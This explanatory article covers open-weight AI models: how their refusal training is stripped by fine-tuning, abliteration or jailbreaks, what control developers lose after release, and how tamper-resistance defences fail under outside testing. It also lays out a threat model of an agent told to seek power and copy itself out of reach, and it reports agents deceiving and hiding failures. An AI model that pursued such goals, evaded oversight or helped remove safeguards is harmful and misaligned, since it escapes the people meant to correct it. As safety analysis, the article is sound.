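# Open-weight AI models without safety rules, and why their misuse is hard to prevent after release

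## What are open-weight models, and what does it mean to run one without safety rules?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download the weights, run the model and change it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal to tie the openness of each release to an assessment of its risks, uses the term in this sense. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's computers, and other people can use it only through a service such as a website. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is closed-weight. The Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models, from three Chinese companies, are open-weight, and in 2026 they trailed the best closed-weight models by only months on several kinds of test.

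Publishing a model's weights has real benefits. An organisation can run the model privately, without sending data to the company that made it. It can also adapt the model to a particular job and count on it not to change or disappear. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists these benefits, along with safety research that needs access to the weights. However, the developer no longer decides who uses the model or for what. This loss of control is the basis for the argument that, once a capable enough model is public, someone will eventually remove its safety rules and tell it to seek power. Several terms in that argument are hard to define, especially "safety rules".

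### Training, fine-tuning and refusal

A language model is in effect a very large formula. Its weights are billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts, as CBS News explains in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A program combines the weights with the user's text, converted into numbers, and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

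Most of the information in a model's weights comes from pretraining. The developer runs the model on an enormous amount of text and compares each prediction with the piece of text that actually comes next. If the model gave that piece a probability p, the error is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting model can continue a chemistry lesson or a half-written computer program. It has no particular tendency to refuse requests, because nothing in pretraining rewards refusal.

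Fine-tuning changes a finished model's behaviour by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. Part of that work is refusal training, which uses examples to teach the model to decline harmful requests. The simplest form of fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, with different examples. What people call a model's safety rules are therefore mostly tendencies spread through its weights. The model file contains no list of prohibitions for a person to read or a program to look up.

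External safeguards, such as content filters, account checks and usage monitors, are programs and procedures that operate outside the model and do not change its weights.

### One harmful request, sent to a service and to a downloaded copy

Suppose someone asks for a working attack on the computer system that holds a hospital's patient records. At a closed service, the user makes this request through an account. A classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable, can block the request before the main model responds. If the request gets through, the main model may decline because of its refusal training. If the model complies anyway, another classifier can block the answer before it reaches the user. The company can also keep a record of such requests and may close the account of a user who makes them repeatedly. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported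 accounts whose activity could have supported the development of biological weapons, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

Now the same person downloads an open-weight model from Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models, runs it on their own computer or a rented one, and types the same words. There is no account with the developer, no classifier unless the person has installed one, and no record that the developer can inspect. Refusal training is the only protection that comes with the weights. If the model refuses, the person can reword the request or ask again, which is how AISI got past the occasional refusals of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in its cyber tests. The person can also change the weights.

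The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of safeguards in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Model-level safeguards are in the weights, and system-level safeguards surround the model. A closed service can have both. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the model-level safeguards, and CAISI cautions that anyone who hosts the model can circumvent these too, however well they resist clever prompts.

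### Open-weight and open-source

Journalists and companies often write "open-source" when they mean open-weight. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) uses "open-source" in its headline and "open-weight" in its text for the same model. Open-source software has public source code. For an AI model, a full equivalent would include the training code and training data, so that outsiders could see what went into the model and rebuild it from scratch. Weights alone do not allow this. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes open-weight models as not fully open-source, though CBS News adds that some, including Kimi, can be both.

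The difference matters little for misuse, because running and fine-tuning a model requires the weights and some standard software, but not the original training data.

### How a model comes to have no safety rules

Some open-weight models lack safety rules because nobody trained them to refuse harmful requests. The simplest case is a model published straight after pretraining. A finished assistant can also have large gaps in its refusals. One example is GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit, gave it offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks, which can serve medicine as well as weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relied on TechCrunch's account of the test.

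CAISI's results show that GLM-5.2 has refusal training. The model refused most of 30 requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when testers added a publicly known jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's refusal training. But it refused none of ten tasks in building exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system, when given up to 300 turns for each. On sensitive biology questions, it complied more often than the American models in the comparison and less often than the other Chinese ones.

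So Z.ai did train the model to refuse some requests, but its refusals depend heavily on wording. The model will probably refuse someone who announces a crime, but may comply if they describe the same work as a technical exercise. SaferAI's cyber result fits this pattern if its tasks were not worded in an openly malicious way. The biology result is harder to reconcile with this pattern, and may reflect a different set of questions.

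Later tests of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026, support the same conclusion. Irregular, an AI security research firm, found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks in the firm's simulations, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so Irregular's separate finding is a useful check on theirs.

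People can also remove a model's safety rules. Fine-tuning on examples of compliance can undo refusal training, and Transformer reports that this takes little expertise or money. Another technique, abliteration, alters a model so that it stops refusing requests of any kind. People then upload the modified models, so others can use them without repeating the work. CBS News found that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models, and Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told the broadcaster that every open-weight model has such a variant. The count includes small and old models as well as strong ones, and doesn't show how many people use them or for what. Researchers have not settled whether developers can make refusals harder to remove.

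Finally, a user can run the weights exactly as the developer published them, without any filters around them. A developer may supply a filter with an open-weight model, or keep filters around its own hosted version, but it cannot make someone who has downloaded the weights use either. According to AISI, monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access. CAISI ran a model this way for legitimate testing when its staff downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and used their own cloud servers, without ever querying Z.ai's service. They warned that tests through such a service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

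A jailbreak is different because it leaves the refusals in the weights and uses a prompt to get around them for the length of a conversation. Closed models can be jailbroken too, but their developers have a chance to notice and respond. Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Once Mindgard got past the first barrier, the model offered dangerous material that nobody had specifically requested and wrote instructions for a second assistant with even fewer limits. Mindgard told Moonshot but had not heard back when CBS News reported the case. If someone had done the same on a private copy, Moonshot would have had no way of finding out.

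### Misuse, loss of control and power-seeking goals

Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which covers the risks in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. The routes it lists include power-seeking, deception and misalignment, which is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what people want from it.

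A power-seeking goal directs a system to gain resources, influence or independence from human control. Such a goal matters most in an agent, which is a model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can pursue a task over many steps. A chatbot told to get rich can only write a plan, but an agent can also open accounts, write software and send messages.

A person who tells an AI agent to seek power can cause both misuse and loss of control. Many discussions treat these as alternatives, in which either a bad person uses an obedient machine or a machine escapes the control of well-meaning people. If someone instructs an agent to acquire money and computing capacity and to keep itself running whatever happens, any harm it does while that person can still switch it off is misuse. If the agent then gets copies of itself running on machines that the person cannot reach, and nobody else can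 stop them, control is lost too, but the harm is still misuse because a person set out to cause it.

The definitions developers use in their own assessments don't fit models run without safety rules well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies an open-weight model, says the risk of loss of control may be critical if a model resists correction so strongly that its operators can no longer reliably observe, steer or stop it. This assumes the operator wants to control the model in these ways, but someone running a model without safety rules may have asked it to resist correction.

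Some tests similarly look only for a model's own inclinations. One set of multiple-choice questions in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* tests whether a model tends to seek power, resources or survival. Beam's developers audited their model to see whether it would attempt misaligned actions when it had the opportunity. A model could pass both kinds of test and still carry out a user's power-seeking goal, because its developer trained it to follow instructions.

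In September 2026, Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. The Straits Times notes that there was no evidence that any had escaped its operators' control independently, in contrast with incidents at American companies.

### The leading models at the end of 2026

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the largest known open-weight model, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, ahead of a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion. Moonshot AI first offered it as a service in July 2026, then published the complete weights with a technical report. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that it ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several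 tests. Moonshot itself conceded that it was a little behind two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The release came during a dispute over whether governments should restrict open weights, in which more than 70 companies signed a letter opposing a ban.

Kimi K3's size limits who can run it. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only part of its network on any one piece of text. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, that part is 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or under 4%. This reduces computation, but the machine ordinarily still needs access to all the weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, well over a hundred times the memory of an ordinary laptop. People who can't pay for a cluster of specialised processors therefore have to use a smaller model.

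Open-weight models can be affordable to use. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long simulated network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, from Anthropic. Costs may differ on private or rented machines.

Z.ai, a Chinese company founded by Tsinghua University researchers in 2019, makes the GLM series. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks of extra safety testing before launching it in August, and NIST has since called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, produced V4 Pro in the spring. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also publish open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most powerful systems largely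 through services they run themselves.

### How far the open-weight models trail

The capability lag is the time between when a closed-weight model reaches some level of ability and when an open-weight model matches it. To measure it, an evaluator gives both kinds of model the same tests, finds the closed model that scored the same as the open one, and calculates the time between their release dates. The measured lag can therefore change with the choice of tests.

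| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Tests | Closest closed model, or lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | A suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5; 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex; 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks on whole networks | Opus 4.5; just under 7 months |
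| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, software, science and mathematics | GPT-5.2; about 6 months by release date |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | Opus 4.6; about 4 months by release date |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber assessment | About 4 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is five or eight months behind the frontier, depending on who measured it and which tests they used. AISI's own results also vary by task. On short tasks, V4 Pro matched a model five months older. AISI also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was released. Long tasks require planning and persistence as well as technical skill, and an attempt to gain power would be a long task. However, AISI thinks its figures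 may slightly understate the open models' abilities, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

CAISI combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance with 400 more points. Combining benchmarks gives a steadier comparison than any single benchmark, but it also averages out strengths in particular fields, which is why GLM-5.2 looks about two months closer on cyber than it does overall.

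The gap has narrowed. In AISI's internal cyber tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months, while the 2026 models trailed by 4 to 7 months.

A lag measured in months can hide a wide gap in ability when the best closed models have just made a jump, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working exploits, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% and GLM-5.2 at 21.4%. In July, American and British government evaluators found that Kimi K3 did not reach the benchmark's most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20, as reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. AISI had warned that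 its lag figures could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat such a jump.

GLM-5.3 appears to have at least part of Mythos Preview's ability to carry out cyberattacks. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 14% for Mythos. But by then the most capable models had improved again. The Straits Times reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's simulations, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical. For cyber work, four to eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long an ability stays available only through closed services, provided companies keep publishing open-weight models close to their best. These tests don't provide an estimate for other abilities that matter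 to gaining power, such as persuasion or running an organisation.

### The argument in four steps

The argument about open-weight models and power-seeking is a chain, and it fails if any link fails:

1. A capable model becomes public. "Capable" has to mean able to do what the last step requires, so a model that is merely the best of its year may fall short.
2. Its safety rules are absent or removed, whether because the developer never trained them in, because someone altered the weights, or because the user runs the model without filters.
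3. Someone gives the model a power-seeking goal and the tools to pursue it.
4. The attempt does serious harm, despite the efforts of other people, and of other AI systems, to stop it.

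## What control does a developer lose when the weights are published?

Publishing a capable model's weights takes away most of the developer's ways to stop misuse. A company that runs a closed service can check who its users are, monitor what they do, filter requests and answers, ban accounts, fix faults and withdraw the model. It can do all of this because every request passes through computers it controls.

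Companies on both sides of the open-weight debate accept that a developer loses some control over a model by publishing its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open release as moving oversight from the developer to the people who use the model. It was written on behalf of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models. Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed, argued in July 2026 that open-weight models may carry more risk because they are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw, though it opposed banning them. It is harder to establish how much these controls achieve while a developer still has them.

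### Checking and monitoring users

The developer of a closed service can ask users to identify themselves before giving them riskier abilities. Anthropic, for example, forbids its users to create malware, but people doing legitimate security work can apply to a verification programme for adjusted access. Once the weights are published, a hosting site can still ask for a name before a download, but the first downloader can then pass the file to someone else.

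Monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single message shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a buyer in Russia used Claude to find goods for defence customers through intermediaries in other countries. Each price query or tender document looked ordinary, but the user described the scheme in briefings as a way around European trade controls. Even on closed services, monitoring is incomplete because some customers' terms prevent the company from keeping any content.

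Tse and colleagues write that the developer cannot detect patterns of abuse in private copies or trace a particular misuse to its source. It can only count downloads, look at the modified variants that people choose to upload, and read reports from victims and researchers.

### Filters and bans

A company can change the filters on a closed service for every user at once. Anthropic, for example, recently added classifiers for requests about high-yield explosives and weapons development. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) considers filters worth releasing alongside open weights, even though users can easily disable them. Such a filter helps a business that wants its chatbot to avoid harmful answers, but does little to stop a person who is looking for them.

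Closed services ban many accounts, but such bans cannot stop anyone from running a private copy of an open-weight model. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, about eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The ban totals are a poor measure of misuse because Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service, and one person can open many accounts.

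### Anthropic's biological cases

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. It said it knew of no private company that had previously published such evidence from its own platform.

The first case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to find and select changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can contribute to vaccines, but the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries the company does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic,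 and informed governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator regained access within days and later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged the weaker models' help mainly clerical. The classifiers made less difference in the other three cases, which involved poxviruses, venoms and toxins. One person used Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and this research could equally have led to medicines.

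Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its suspicions, and it has a commercial interest in showing that closed services are safer. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* misapplied one of the company's caveats to these cases. Anthropic had written that tests of models cannot show whether anyone would use an ability to make weapons. It did write, though, that it did not take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

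The cases support filtering and monitoring more than bans. The first operator was back within days of being banned. But a blocked request led to the discovery of a network, and a filter pushed the bird flu researcher onto weaker models. If the chikungunya researchers had written their application with a private copy of an open-weight model, its developer would have received no alert and had nothing to investigate.

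In another case from the same disclosure, a consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, used Claude to build the country's intelligence service a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the finished platform kept working because it used a language model running on its owner's premises.

### A user noticed on the tenth day

Suppose a person starts using a model to write fake invoices to a hospital, and someone notices on the tenth day. On a closed service, an employee of the company that runs it may notice while following up an alert. If the company has kept the conversations, it can work out which invoices the user has already sent and warn the hospital. It can also ban the account, look for others that share a payment card or network address, and adjust its filters. But the user still has everything the model has already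 written and can try to open another account.

The effect of an account ban depends on how quickly the company detects the user and how quickly the user returns. If each account lasts d days and replacing it takes r days, the user has access d/(d + r) of the time. With ten days to detection and three days to return, that is 10/13, or 77%. If the company detects each account after one day, the user's access falls to 25% of the time. Slow bans do little by themselves to stop a persistent user. However, many people will give up, and each new account gives the company another chance to catch those who don't.

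If the same person runs a private copy of an open-weight model, the developer is unlikely to notice. The hospital may question an invoice and call the police, who can trace the payments. Even if the police contact the developer, it has no conversations to read and may be unable to confirm that its model wrote the invoices. On the eleventh day the user can keep using the same model. Stopping them is up to the hospital, its bank, the police or, if the user has rented a computer, the company that owns it.

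### Repairing a fault and withdrawing a model

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Casper and colleagues add that outside evaluators found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* told users that they were already using the earlier version and that the company was testing further fixes. Users did not have to install anything, because the model ran on OpenAI's computers.

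OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, people were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI had found a similar fault in it, the company could have published corrected weights and asked people to switch, but the old copies would have kept working. Tse and colleagues write that a fix for an open-weight model works only if the people who build on it choose to adopt it. That choice also protects users from bad updates, since a downloaded copy would not have changed the way GPT-4o did in April.

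A closed developer can also withdraw a model completely. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The US government had ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals. Anthropic may have cut off everyone because it had no quick way to sort customers by nationality, which would suggest that identity checks on closed services are fairly shallow. The episode also shows that a government can use a developer's control over a closed model.

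The ability to withdraw a model also matters if people lose control of an AI agent. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. There may be no such evidence yet, but open release does remove one way to stop such an agent. If the agent depends on a closed model, the company can stop serving the model, and the agent then has to find another one or stop. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this to an agent that runs on its own copy.

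### The LLaMA leak

A developer can lose these controls without deciding to publish. On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. It licensed the weights for non-commercial use only and approved researchers' applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights by torrent, a method in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. Some later accounts mistakenly name the leaked model as Llama 2, its successor, which Meta released openly in July 2023.

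Meta had chosen who received the weights, but each recipient then held a complete copy. The risk of a leak under this kind of restricted release grows with every recipient. If each one independently has a probability p of leaking the file, the probability that at least one of n recipients does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an illustrative 1% chance each and 100 recipients, that is 63%, so vetting that works well for individuals can fail for a group. Meta could have kept the weights and given researchers access through a service instead, but that would have ruled out research that needs to inspect or change the weights.

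### Abilities that nobody could draw out on release day

A developer normally tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, using the methods available at the time. Published weights remain available as those methods improve, so the developer also has to consider what people may later get the model to do.

People have used Llama 3.1 405B to illustrate this point. Meta published this 405-billion-parameter model in July 2024, before there were cheap ways to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. By early 2025, according to the argument, anyone could have converted it with about 1,000 training examples.

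The evidence comes from *s1*, in which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with a different model. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning for each. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these examples, chosen because they were difficult, varied and well presented. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, or about seven processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, that costs about $21, though preparing the examples took further work and computing.

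On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the original model scored 26.7% and the fine-tuned one 50.0%. The score rose to 56.7% with "budget forcing", which controls how long the model reasons. When the model is about to stop, the program running it adds the word "Wait", so the model continues and sometimes corrects itself. The gain was smaller on a set of graduate-level science questions, from 49.0% to 59.6%, and OpenAI's o1-preview did much better, at 73.3%.

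So *s1* supports the general point, but not the specific claim about Llama. Muennighoff and colleagues did not test Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost 13 times the size of their model. Their follow-up models, called s1.1, also came from the Qwen family, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). If computing time rose in proportion to size, training the Llama model in the same way would take about 90 processor-hours, which is still a small amount, although holding such a large model in memory takes more machines. It is less certain that the Llama model would improve as much. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their model had already learned to reason from its pretraining data, and that fine-tuning merely activated this ability. If they are right, the result depends on the pretraining data, which may differ between Llama and Qwen models. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026)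 treats the suggestion as established, but relies on the same experiment.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes the apparent benefit of longer reasoning mainly, and perhaps entirely, to the low scores models get when their reasoning is cut short. That is a reason to doubt how much adding "Wait" helps, but it does not affect the increase from 26.7% to 50.0%, which came from fine-tuning alone.

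The Gemini examples may have taught the model something new instead of activating an existing ability. This matters little for a release decision, because either way people used the published weights to obtain abilities that the original tests had not measured. Someone testing Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 could not have used these examples, because the Gemini model that wrote them did not yet exist.

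Tests before release therefore give a minimum estimate of what a model can be made to do. When a new training method appears, any developer can repeat its tests. A closed developer can then restrict the model if the results are worrying, but an open-weight developer can't restrict copies that people already have. Tse and colleagues recommend setting stricter limits on dangerous abilities before an open release because there are no central controls afterwards. Another approach is to judge a model by how much computation went into training it, which later discoveries do not change. But two models trained with the same amount of computation can have very different skills, so this measure is a poor guide to any particular danger.

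Hidden abilities in an old model matter less once a better open-weight model is available. By the time *s1* appeared, DeepSeek had published R1, a reasoning model that scored 79.8% on the same competition problems, so few people would have gained much by upgrading an older Llama. The danger is greatest when a newly released model is the strongest available in some field, because a new method could then give people an ability that no other public model has.

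### The influence that remains

After publishing the weights, a developer can still try to limit misuse by setting licence terms, releasing a better model, and asking hosting sites to remove copies. A licence can forbid harmful uses, and established companies have reason to comply because the developer can sue them. Enforcing it against anyone else requires finding out who broke it, which is difficult without monitoring. A better model attracts people who want the best one available and can include stronger safeguards, but someone who has removed the old model's refusals has little reason to switch.

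Hosting sites can take down the weights or a modified variant when the developer asks. Meta sent takedown requests after the LLaMA leak, but people who already had the files could keep sharing them. Casper and colleagues think ending hosted service can still make a model much less accessible. Ending hosted service matters most for models as large as Kimi K3. However, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, and these groups can save a copy before anyone tries to remove the weights.

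## Can safety rules be built into the weights so that they cannot be removed?

Researchers have not yet found a safety rule that survives whatever the person holding the weights does to them. They keep looking because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the protections that sit outside the weights. One approach is to train a finished model so that its refusals are harder to undo. Another is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The second approach has worked much better in tests, but those tests used small models, and the approach suits some dangers far more than others.

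### Why refusal is fragile

Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests but removes little of what it learned during pretraining. A model that declines to explain how a nerve agent works may still hold the explanation in its weights. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes refusals as "behavioral layers on top of knowledge the model still has".

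Someone who wants to remove the refusals therefore doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry. They only have to change a general habit, and a language model readily extends a new habit from a few examples to requests it has never seen. Refusal training relies on the same tendency, so refusals are easy to add and remove. A few steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights, can be enough, according to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may lose some of them by accident.

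Removing a model's refusals used to take time and expertise. By May 2026 it could take a few minutes, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do what had been a job for a senior employee of a leading AI company.

The number of published variants has also grown. Hugging Face listed about 600 under the usual search term in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026, and CBS News later counted more than 8,000. These counts miss variants with different labels and may include several versions of the same model, so they are better evidence of growth than of the total.

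### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the weights. Researchers who try to increase it treat the task as an optimisation problem. Let θ stand for the weights, C(θ) for the model's performance on ordinary tasks, and H(θ) for its performance on harmful ones. An attack a turns the weights θ into new weights a(θ). A(B) is the set of all attacks that cost no more than a budget B, such as 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. The developer then looks for the weights that maximise

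C(θ) − λ · max H(a(θ)), where the maximum is over all attacks a in A(B).

C(θ) keeps the model useful. The other term subtracts the harmful performance that remains after the most successful attack within the budget. The number λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up to reduce this harmful performance.

Nobody can calculate that maximum, because an attacker can vary the examples, their order, the training method and much else. Many defences therefore use a short simulated attack instead. The training program attacks a copy of the current weights, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would be less effective. *TAR*, a defence introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), roughly follows this method. It first scrambles the model's internal response to text about weapons, then trains the model against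 simulated attacks so that the scrambling survives them.

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and found two broad strategies. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can succeed by denying the attacker either one. "Anchoring" defences try to stop harmful training from having any effect. "Self-destruction" defences try to make harmful training ruin the model's general abilities. One of these, CTRAP, simulates a single step of harmful training and trains the resulting copy to answer ordinary conversation with only a fixed error message.

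### What happened when other researchers tested the defences

Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal response to harmful questions towards random noise. The developers of RepNoise had fine-tuned their model on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, and reported that it still refused more than 90% of the test questions. Their program always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack five times with the same model, settings, code and data, but shuffled the examples. In some runs, shuffling alone made the defence fail.

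TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues used only existing kinds of attack, and found that TAR too could fail when they changed the random order of the fine-tuning data. Their results for the defences also depended on which training program ran the attack, on small changes to its settings, and on how the testers formatted their questions.

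The original tests tried only a few of the attacks in A(B) and missed stronger ones nearby. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers claim only what they have tested, as the makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it does not cover better tools or more time.

Chance still affects results in newer work. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a newer defence called BECON, and repeats two attacks with three random seeds, which set chance elements such as the order of examples. In one attack, RepNoise's harmfulness score (lower is better) was about 16 with the first seed but 44 and 37 with the others, while BECON's stayed between 24 and 28. The first run alone would have made RepNoise look like the better defence.

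Averages can also mislead, because an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the most harmful result. In the other attack, both defences averaged about 33, but RepNoise's worst run reached 46, while BECON's reached only 34. The formula takes the maximum, so the worst run is what counts, and by that measure BECON did better in both attacks.

A defence that holds up across random seeds may still fail under a longer attack. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, passing through the data three times. They did this at each of three learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, making 72 runs in total.

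All 72 models ended up more harmful than they were at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 finished within 0.013 of the undefended version. However, a defence called VAA kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several other runs the attack also damaged the model's general abilities, which is what a self-destruction defence is designed to cause.

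Zloczower and colleagues attribute the weakness to the developer having to choose a defence before release, while the attacker chooses the number of attack steps afterwards. If the developer trained against simulated attacks of 100 steps, that training does not directly keep harmful performance low after 1,000. The developer could use more compute to simulate longer attacks, but an attacker can always add more steps.

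An attacker may not need fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that someone who runs a model privately can manipulate its prompts or internal activity at much lower cost, without changing the weights. A defence against fine-tuning may offer no protection against this, because A(B) does not include it.

Defences can look much stronger in their developers' tests than in other people's. Developers often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but Casper and colleagues put the best result under outside testing at several hundred fine-tuning steps. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current methods.

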